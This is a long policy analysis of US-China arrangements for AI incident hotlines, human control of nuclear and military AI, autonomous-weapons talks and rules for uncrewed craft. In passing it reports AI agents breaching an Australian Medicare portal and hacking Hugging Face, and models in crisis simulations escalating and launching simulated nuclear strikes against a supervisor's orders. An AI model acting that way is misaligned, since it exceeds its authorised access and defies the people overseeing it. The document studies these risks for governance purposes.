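Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose placing the alert line inside a permanent body called AIRID. Officials there would develop shared definitions and categories of AI incidents, and routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules. They would also write the procedures for notifying each other, and meet after an incident to consult and review it.

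Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group that oversees several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as an autonomous drone flying at a foreign warship. Including industry addresses a criticism by Lim and Kok, who say the American proposal lacks private-sector involvement.

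Godek and Elmgren would set up AIRID in phases. Starting with definitions and routine exchange makes sense, because without a shared definition each side will decide for itself what it owes the other. But the two governments could spend years on this easiest phase, defining categories of risk, without setting up the emergency line. So a basic line with named duty officers should probably come at the start, even if the criteria for using it are crude.

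The model for AIRID is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998. A commentary from the U.S. Naval Institute traces many of its provisions to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it evoked the Cold War. Delegations meet every year, take turns hosting and keep the details private so that officers can speak freely. In 2014 and 2015 the ministries added rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and between aircraft, including a promise not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons or fire-control radar.

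Godek and Elmgren conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue on shared risks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side benefits. The naval talks have continued, with delegations meeting in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported that in Shanghai the delegations reviewed the past year under the encounter rules and discussed topics for 2027.

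The meetings have not made the encounters safe, however. Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) found in *Crisis Avoidance* that most military encounters in Asia's seas and skies between 2010 and 2022 were between American and Chinese forces. The Naval Institute commentary gives several reasons why these rules have worked less well than those agreed with the Soviet Union. The two governments disagree about what foreign warships may do within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. The United States wants its crews to be safe there, while China also wants them to leave. An American admiral, Samuel Paparo, said he believed that Chinese units had orders to be aggressive. Publicity has also made it harder to be frank. In the 1980s a Soviet admiral admitted in a private review that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished, but commanders now often learn of an alleged offence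 from social media.

Some of these problems would be milder for AI accidents. Beijing may gain something when an American patrol feels unsafe, but neither government seems likely to gain from an AI agent that nobody controls. Disagreement over definitions would be almost as much of a problem. If China regards an intrusion into a server as espionage and the United States regards it as a malfunction, the delegations will talk past each other, as they have about the South China Sea.

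### How earlier hotlines performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's long messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link the next year. They used teletype because written messages gave leaders time to think and gave translators an exact text to work from. Operators encrypted the traffic and exchanged test messages around the clock.

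The hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. This was close to the ideal use of an incident channel, because the Soviets could see the aircraft but not why they were flying. But two days later Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

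Leaders used the hotline again during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war in the Middle East. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Jimmy Carter sent a protest. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited them, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue. In 2016 the Obama administration used a newer channel for cyber incidents to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow denied any involvement. The equipment worked reliably, but the links helped most when one side had an innocent explanation to give, and much less when the sender was complaining about something the other side had done on purpose.

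The American experience with China has been worse. Elmgren and Koh report that Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls also went unanswered in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days before diplomats in Beijing negotiated their release. The naval agreement, by then three years old, had not prevented the collision, but it gave the two militaries a forum to discuss it later that year.

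In August 2022 Beijing protested against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the meetings under the naval agreement. It did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh think the other cancellations made the link effectively unusable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his counterpart. Military contacts did not properly resume until Xi Jinping agreed to reopen them when he met Joe Biden that November.

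### Whether Beijing will withhold contact

This record supports a serious objection to the AI channel, which is that Beijing treats contact as a reward and withdraws it to show displeasure. Beijing may also demand concessions in return for contact. In June 2023 China's defence minister declined a meeting with his American counterpart while the United States kept him under sanctions. A line that works most of the year is of little use if it is unavailable during crises.

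Elmgren and Koh take the objection seriously, but reply that a government will not use a channel as leverage if it needs the channel as much as the other side does. They think the two governments' fears are converging. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar point to Lim and Kok, arguing that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities and can leave strategic trust for later. Elmgren and Koh also want civilian agencies to run the line, because governments tend to cut military contact when a dispute breaks out.

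The United States also withholds contact. It postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the balloon, and it let the Geneva dialogue on AI lapse in 2025. Calls to China may also go unanswered for reasons other than punishment. Until the leadership has settled on a position, a Chinese official who answers may have nothing he is permitted to say. Agreed text could help, because an official who only has to acknowledge a message needs no instructions from above.

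The Naval Institute commentary instead proposes an agreement between the two governments, arguing that one between defence ministries carries too little weight in China's system and would be less likely to survive political shocks. The AI channel already meets part of this condition because it comes from the presidents. But the line that Chinese officials did not answer in 1999 and 2001 also connected the two capitals at the highest level, so high rank alone does not guarantee that a call will be answered.

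The objection is mostly right about military lines but less convincing about a civilian line for accidents, which nobody has tried yet. Running the civilian line through the trade talks would tempt either side to use it as a bargaining chip. The best sign that it might survive a dispute would be technical staff continuing to use it regularly through a month of poor relations between the two sides.

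### The military memorandum

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised at the September summit to speed up work on communications for military crises in general. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on the subject "as soon as possible".

American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November in a working group on crisis communications and prevention. According to the American readout, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The readout did not mention signing an agreement. On 15 November, the Russian magazine Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) cited a South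 China Morning Post report that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit. It said disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks.

The memorandum still appears to be unsigned. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026), a long account of recent military contacts published on 20 November, the day after the summit, mentions no signing. It reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", which would be an odd request if the two militaries had just completed one. If the South China Morning Post is right about the cause, Washington is responsible for this delay, which is further evidence against the idea that only Beijing holds such arrangements back.

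The memorandum would matter for AI in weapons, although it is not specifically about AI. If an autonomous boat rammed a foreign patrol vessel, naval commanders would need to talk to each other, and a civilian AI office would learn of the collision from them.

### A test case in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The United States and Australia are close allies that share intelligence, so hostility between governments cannot explain the delay of about three months.

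If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and a working channel had existed, each stage would have called for messages like the invented ones below.

| Stage | Message from Washington | What Beijing could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours of the company's discovery | An American company's agent has entered this portal, at these times, using these accounts. No government directed it. The company is shutting it down. | Block the accounts, preserve its own logs, and tell its security services that this may be an accident |
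| Over the next few days | The agent opened or copied these records and obtained these passwords. It did or did not reach other systems. | Compare the list with its logs, change passwords and ask questions |
| When the company has contained the agent | The agent has stopped, and this is how the company checked. These copies of the data have been found and deleted. | End its emergency measures, or report signs that the access is continuing |
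| Some weeks later | This is why the agent did it, why monitoring missed it and what the company has changed. | Question the engineers and decide whether to seek compensation |

The earliest message would reduce crisis risk the most. Chinese investigators who found the intrusion themselves would have good reason to suspect American intelligence, and might retaliate before anyone in Washington knew what had happened. The suspicion would be stronger if many AI agents acted together. Lim and Kok mention a July 2026 case in which 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An intrusion on that scale could easily look like an organised campaign to the victim.

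A breach like the one in Australia might not have triggered an alert even with a working channel. A breach with minor effects would not meet Elmgren and Koh's threshold of needing an urgent, large-scale response, so it would be left to routine information sharing. Bessent's standard, a possible threat to national security, might cover a foreign AI agent inside a government health database, but officials could argue about that for days. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised entry by an AI system into another government's computers, whatever the damage. This would produce more messages about small events and give duty officers on both sides some practice in using the channel.

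The US government can also report only what it knows. The company has the agent's logs, and it may need weeks to recognise that strange activity was a breach, or that the portal belonged to a foreign government. Its lawyers may then advise it to say nothing until the facts are certain. Voluntary testing before release doesn't show officials what a particular agent does afterwards. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and could cause confusion or misperception. They would start building the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems may take too long to develop.

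That seems right, but if Beijing asks about an intrusion and Washington answers in good faith that it knows of no American involvement, a company's disclosure three months later will make the answer look like a lie. Until companies have to report quickly, it would be safer for Washington to reply that it has asked the developers and will answer again by a fixed date. Harsh penalties could make the problem worse. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, warns in its summary of a workshop in Singapore that overly punitive responses to incident reports may discourage companies from being open. Governments could avoid this by punishing late reports much more severely than prompt ones.

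### Silence and disbelief

A government that does know about an incident may still keep quiet. A warning is also an admission, which the other side can use to demand compensation or embarrass the sender at the United Nations. The details may reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or how its developer monitors it. If the incident exposed an unrepaired software flaw, a warning helps the rival's hackers find it. If Washington learned of a Chinese company's accident by spying on the company, it could not warn a third country without risking exposure of its source.

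Narrow messages reduce these drawbacks, since a recipient can close a portal without learning how the agent was trained. Confidential reviews would also ease the problem of blame, as they did for the Soviet admiral. But recipients have less reason to believe what a sender tells them when the sender leaves more out.

A message calling an intrusion an accident is more convincing if it includes evidence that the recipient can check and that an attacker would be reluctant to share. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to have been an accident or an American operation, and Washington then says it was an accident. Washington would always say so after a real accident, but might also say so eight times in ten after a deliberate attack, as cover. Beijing should then put the chance of an accident at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent, hardly more than before. Now suppose the message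 includes logs and account names that Beijing can check against its own records, and that an attacker would risk handing these over only two times in ten. The chance of an accident rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the logic follows Kydd's costly signals.

Routine use also helps, because officials who have checked twenty small reports and found them accurate have some reason to believe the next one. The experts whom Kulkarni and colleagues consulted considered hotlines reasonably effective in crises, but noted that the United States and China have a poor record of using them, and recommended using them in quiet periods too. They also worried that governments might report incidents selectively. If each side reports only the incidents in which it was blameless, the other will learn to discount its reports.

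## Rules for military use of AI

Rules for military use of AI settle in advance which decisions a person must make, whereas governments use an alert channel after something has gone wrong. The United States and China began with the decision to use nuclear weapons, which they found easiest to settle.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement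 before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). It is a political commitment without definitions, checks or a date for further talks.

Human control means that a person, not an AI system, makes a specified decision. The Lima statement specifies only one such decision, which comes near the end of a long series of tasks that AI could do.

| Stage | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
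|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a flash of heat is a missile launch | No |
| Intelligence | Estimate whether the rival is preparing to attack, or find its mobile launchers | No |
| Planning | Draw up and rank the options a leader will see | No |
| Decision | Order the use of a weapon | Yes |
| Execution | Authenticate and transmit the order | Unclear |

A leader could therefore keep control of the decision while AI supplied almost all the information behind it. Human control helped in September 1983 because the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his own reasons to doubt the early-warning system. When it indicated that five American missiles were on their way, he reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new equipment.

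A hypothetical example shows how easily a person could go wrong without such reasons. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. An AI system catches every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would raise about one real alert and 100 false ones, so any single alert has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. A president who orders retaliation knowing only that the system is right 99.99 per cent of the time has exercised human control but is almost certainly wrong. More training data would help, but CNAS points out that large data sets may not exist for events as rare as a nuclear attack.

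Planning tools carry a different risk, because one biased towards escalation could matter a great deal even if it had no power to launch anything. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results from twelve newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the experiments are weak evidence of how current systems would perform as advisers.

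Current plans are close to this. The Pentagon has been building a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which uses AI to collect and analyse information from every branch of the armed forces so that commanders can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the project's five lines of work is to connect nuclear command and communications to the network. The Lima statement doesn't restrict such a connection.

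### Whether the statement changed anything

Critics such as MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement only put existing practice into words. Sullivan's explanation supports them. According to The Edge Singapore, he said the agreement did not come from any concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

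That American promise was broader than the joint one, because the word "informing" also covers early warning and intelligence. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a text with similar wording. China did not, though it may have had other objections. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. The two governments seem to have ruled out AI only in the step where neither wanted it, and not in early warning or intelligence, where both might want it.

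Defenders reply that governments can extend a norm once they have declared it. Sullivan called human control over the decision "a good place to start", and Sun Chenghao's proposal to add other nuclear powers and more detailed rules follows the same reasoning. A public promise also matters more later than now, because a future government that wanted to automate part of a launch decision would have to break the promise or argue that it didn't apply, and officials who opposed the change could cite it.

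The best test of this reply so far came at the UN General Assembly. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), applies "human control and oversight" to the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, and so to much more of the chain. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, which means that China abstained. India also abstained, if RSIS is counting the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

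Nuclear-armed governments accept human control over the decision to use the weapons but reject a UN demand for human control over the whole system. They may have had other reasons for their votes, since the resolution also calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made their own promises of human control in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to the Trump administration's general outlook on advanced AI. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, so the debate can continue there. Governments could extend the norm in the Lima statement but have not yet done so.

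### The understanding Bessent described

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent described a much wider agreement between the two presidents. He told CNBC that, under it, people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, AsiaOne reported, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

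No written statement from the talks contains this understanding. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is consistent with what Bessent said but doesn't mention military operations. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent, as Treasury Secretary, has no authority over the armed forces. The presidents may well have agreed on something in conversation, but officers in either country have no written guidance on what to do differently.

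Bessent's phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include an AI system choosing a supply truck's route, while "major military actions" would exclude most of what armed forces do. A rule about how an operation is launched might not apply to anything after the launch.

### "Major", "involved" and "autonomous"

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people in danger, the target or the political consequences. A person could be "involved" by approving each target, by watching the system and being able to stop it, or by giving a single order hours earlier.

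Governments and organisations also define autonomy differently. The UN guidance quoted in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses almost the same definition and adds that users probably won't know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each target.

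China proposed a much narrower category in Geneva in 2022, describing "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expected. If a weapon has to meet all of these criteria, almost any drone that can be switched off falls outside the category. Two governments could therefore promise not to let AI act autonomously but have entirely different weapons in mind.

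Three military uses show how much depends on these words.

| | Drone swarm | Missile defence battery | Cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "major"? | Each strike may be small, but together they can amount to a large attack | Usually not, unless the battery hits an airliner or a crewed military aircraft | Nobody may know until the damage has spread |
| Weakest form of human involvement | A commander orders the launch | A commander switches on automatic mode | An officer approves the operation |
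| Strongest form of human involvement | A person approves every target | A person approves every interception | A person approves entry into every network |
| What the system does alone under the weakest form | Finds and attacks its targets | Identifies and fires at incoming objects | Chooses its route and what to disable |

Suppose a commander sends 200 drones to search a stretch of sea for landing craft and attack what they find. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target needs 67 minutes to approve them all. If the attack must end within five minutes, the operator has 1.5 seconds per target, and approval becomes a formality. Fourteen operators could spend 20 seconds on each target, but only while their radio links survived jamming. Under a more realistic rule, a person would approve the search area, the type of target and a time limit, and would still be able to recall the drones.

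A missile defence battery has even less time. A missile travelling at 1.7 kilometres per second, first seen 80 kilometres away, arrives in 47 seconds. A trained crew might approve one interception in that time, but probably not twenty at once, so such batteries often have an automatic mode. Most people would accept a machine shooting down a missile, but it could shoot down something else by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three people. In the Tornado case, a human was involved by any of Bessent's phrases, since the crew fired after the system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

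In a cyber operation, it can be hard to tell which effects a person decided on. Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Officers decided to release it, but nobody chose most of its victims. With an AI agent that chose its own route through foreign networks, people could decide even less of what happens. The word "military" is also a problem here, because a government can give the work to an intelligence agency and say that no military operation took place. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities.

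The weakest form of involvement would allow all three uses, so neither country would have to change anything. The strongest would require both to give up ways of fighting they consider essential. The presidents, if they discussed the details at all, probably meant something near the weakest. A promise between these extremes would be more useful. For example, the two governments could agree that no AI system may attack the other's territory, or a ship or aircraft with people on board, unless a named officer has approved that particular attack. This would cover the incidents most likely to start a war and still let batteries shoot down missiles without that approval.

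CNAS gives reasons to doubt Bessent's statement that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Some American analysts use the term "hyperwar" for fighting that is too fast for people to follow, which some Chinese analysts call "battlefield singularity". When he was deputy defence secretary, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to machines that made faster decisions, even bad ones. A military that feared losing because it decided too slowly would let machines make decisions it would rather leave to people. The agreement is therefore more likely to hold during peacetime patrols than in a war, when both sides would also find it hardest to tell what the other's software was doing.

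### Declarations open to all

Wider groups of countries have been writing more detailed rules since 2023. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy that February and opened it for endorsement in November. The declaration isn't legally binding, but governments that endorse it promise to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems for clearly defined uses, train operators, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, mostly American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not. The February draft contained a sentence on human control in nuclear decisions, but the final version left it out.

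The declaration first appeared in The Hague at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced a non-binding text. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, but neither the United States nor China did. Between the second and third summits, a REAIM commission of experts published a guidance report after 18 months of work, according to HCSS, the Dutch research centre that serves as its secretariat.

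The two founders also took the subject to the United Nations. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, a statement to a General Assembly committee, describes their 2024 text as the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. The United States voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. A follow-up resolution passed in December 2025 with 167 votes in favour and five against, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the follow-up led to the first UN meeting on military AI in general, an "informal exchange" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. States consulted there but did not negotiate.

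| Date | Text | Support | Main military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | US and China endorsed it; Russia and India did not |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | 58 states by late 2024 | US led it; China, Russia and India stayed out |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | About 60 states | US endorsed it; China, Russia and India did not |
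| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | US and Russia against; China abstained |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | 167 for, 5 against | US and Russia against |
| February 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña | 35 of 85 states attending | US and China did not sign |
| October 2026 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | US and Russia against; China and India not among the opponents |
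| November 2026 | Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 parties | All four accepted it |

The United States and China have moved away from these texts at different times. China endorsed only the first REAIM document, which was the vaguest. The United States wrote one declaration and supported two others, then withdrew its support under Trump. This is partly because the texts became more detailed and partly because the administration in Washington changed. The Trump administration seems to object more to the United Nations writing rules than to human involvement itself, as Michael Kratsios's warning about global governance suggested. It voted against the 2025 resolution on nuclear command, but then counted human involvement among its achievements in Shenzhen.

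### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva decision

Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and India, act by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. They last adopted a protocol in 2003. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade.

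Pressure for a treaty grew during 2026. In August the UN and the Red Cross jointly called for negotiations, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the convention's parties to negotiate "an instrument". The vote on a milder text the year before was 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

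The five opponents in October were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). India, which voted against the first such resolution in 2023, was no longer among them.

Diplomats also disagreed over the timetable. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the coming conference, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiation each year. Agreeing to a "protocol" mattered more than the dates because it would have committed governments to drafting something legally binding.

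The conference ran past its scheduled end on 20 November into the next day before the parties agreed that the expert group would develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called the agreement a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate diluted.

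The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing laws of war were enough. News accounts differ on who was responsible. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) singles out Russia's opposition, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

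China and India have taken more complicated positions, though neither is close to that of the pro-treaty states. China has said for years that it would support a ban on autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition would leave its own programmes largely untouched. India considers the convention the right place for the discussion and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, many fewer than the 163 that voted for "an instrument" in October. Some governments presumably supported that resolution because the word "instrument" left open whether the result would be legally binding.

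The experts already have a draft to build on. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) found that the draft report of the group's 2024–2026 sessions captured much of the substance of its discussions and reflected areas of convergence. The central standard in the group's working draft is "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The phrase allows for different kinds of supervision for a missile defence battery and a drone swarm. But a commander would need further rules for each context to apply it, and governments are likely to fight over those rules.

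### Broad membership without the main powers

Supporters of broad agreements argue that the leading powers need not join at the start. Most countries will buy or copy autonomous weapons instead of inventing them, so common rules on testing and training could prevent many accidents. They also argue that a large majority of countries can make a practice disreputable by rejecting it. Allies of the powers that stay out may refuse to host a weapon or share data with it. When the powers do want an agreement, they will already have definitions to work from.

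The main weakness of these agreements is that members still have to defend themselves against countries outside them. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, China, Russia and India never did, and several European members have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, Ukraine's neighbours would face the same pressure to withdraw, probably sooner, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both rely heavily on drones.

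Whether the United States and China both join an agreement matters much more for tension between them than whether a hundred other countries do. Austria's promise to keep its own weapons under control does not help an American officer watching a Chinese drone approach. Both governments have supported only two of the broad texts, the Hague call to action and the Geneva mandate. The call to action required very little of them, and the mandate has not yet produced any rules. The consensus rule frustrates the treaty's supporters, but it also keeps both governments in the talks.

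The Geneva talks could help with the understanding from Shenzhen even if they never produce a treaty. American and Chinese experts will spend two years discussing what human judgement means for different weapons, and they could use the results in a text of their own. Both governments would have to let their delegates discuss real systems, but governments that want to keep their options open have good reason to keep the discussion abstract.

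### When uncrewed craft meet crewed ones

Narrower rules cover how ships and aircraft behave when they meet. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy captain, writes in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's behaviour would have broken the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

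The rules that the United States and China agreed in 2014 and 2015 have a similar gap. Shugart finds that the definitions in the 2014 memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. This fits the law of the sea, which defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and military crew. The 2015 supplement on aircraft is ambiguous about drones and gives little guidance on encounters between two of them. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many Pacific navies have adopted, also leaves out uncrewed vessels. Even the ordinary rules for preventing collisions are written for ships with a master on board.

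| What the older rules assume | What an uncrewed craft changes |
|---|---|
| People on the bridge whom a bright light or laser could blind | The likely interference is with cameras, sensors and the control link |
| A radio operator who answers on a standard frequency | The craft may have no way to answer, and silence can look hostile |
| A captain responsible for avoiding a collision | Responsibility lies with a remote operator, or with whoever approved the software |
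| A crew that can call for help | Nobody on board can report that the craft is out of control |

Suppose a Chinese frigate meets an American uncrewed vessel in the South China Sea and jams its control link. The 2014 memorandum does not prohibit this. The vessel then follows its preset instructions for a lost signal, which might be to stop, go home or continue its patrol. The frigate's captain doesn't know which, and gets no answer by radio. If the vessel turns towards the frigate, the captain has to guess whether it is attacking.

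A human crew could use its judgement. CNAS gives the example of the order "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which officers can understand but the autonomous systems of 2021 could not. AI models have since become much better at interpreting such instructions, but the frigate's captain still doesn't know what the American vessel has been told to do or how it will interpret the order. Neither government is likely to publish its rules of engagement.

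Shugart offers three ways to close the gap. The United States could declare, alone or with its allies, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could do this immediately, though Shugart warns that Beijing might become more suspicious if the United States moved first. The two governments could instead extend the current texts with small amendments. Or they could negotiate new rules, such as a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, a signal that a craft is no longer under control, and areas where drones would have to be unarmed during a crisis.

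The small amendments look like the best place to begin. They would add jamming and the blinding of sensors to the list of actions to avoid, and give uncrewed craft a standard way to identify themselves. Each navy can see whether the other is following such rules without inspecting its software. This matters because, in Shugart's account, China tends to think that verification favours the stronger side and wants trust to come first. The signal for loss of control would be the most valuable of the new rules, since it would let the frigate's captain know that the silent vessel is out of control. But a navy could also send it to excuse a deliberate approach.

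A reasonable argument against giving drones too much protection is that leaders react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing people, so a government can show resolve by attacking a drone without committing the other side to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would be disproportionate to kill an estimated 150 people. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. These incidents would have been much more serious if the countries involved had treated every drone as a warship. The amendments could avoid this by regulating behaviour towards uncrewed craft without giving them a warship's legal status.

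Countries may also harass each other more when they risk losing only drones, and some of those encounters will go wrong. Rules for encounters help mainly when neither side wants a collision. India and China had several agreements to keep their disputed border calm, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there from 2020, though Shugart thinks the agreements may have limited the number of deaths. He also reports that in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures could fail in a full crisis, when each side might want to use its drones aggressively because they carry no crew. The United States and China should therefore agree on the rules while patrols are still routine. Their officers already meet every year to review the older rules and could start on the new ones without waiting for another summit.

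## Limits on developing and spreading powerful models

Limits on AI development require a government to stop its own companies from building or releasing certain systems and to trust its rival to do the same. Rules for encounters at sea are less demanding because they leave each navy free to build whatever it likes. The main proposals for AI range from comparing test methods to halting work towards superintelligence.

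| Proposal | What a party gives up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
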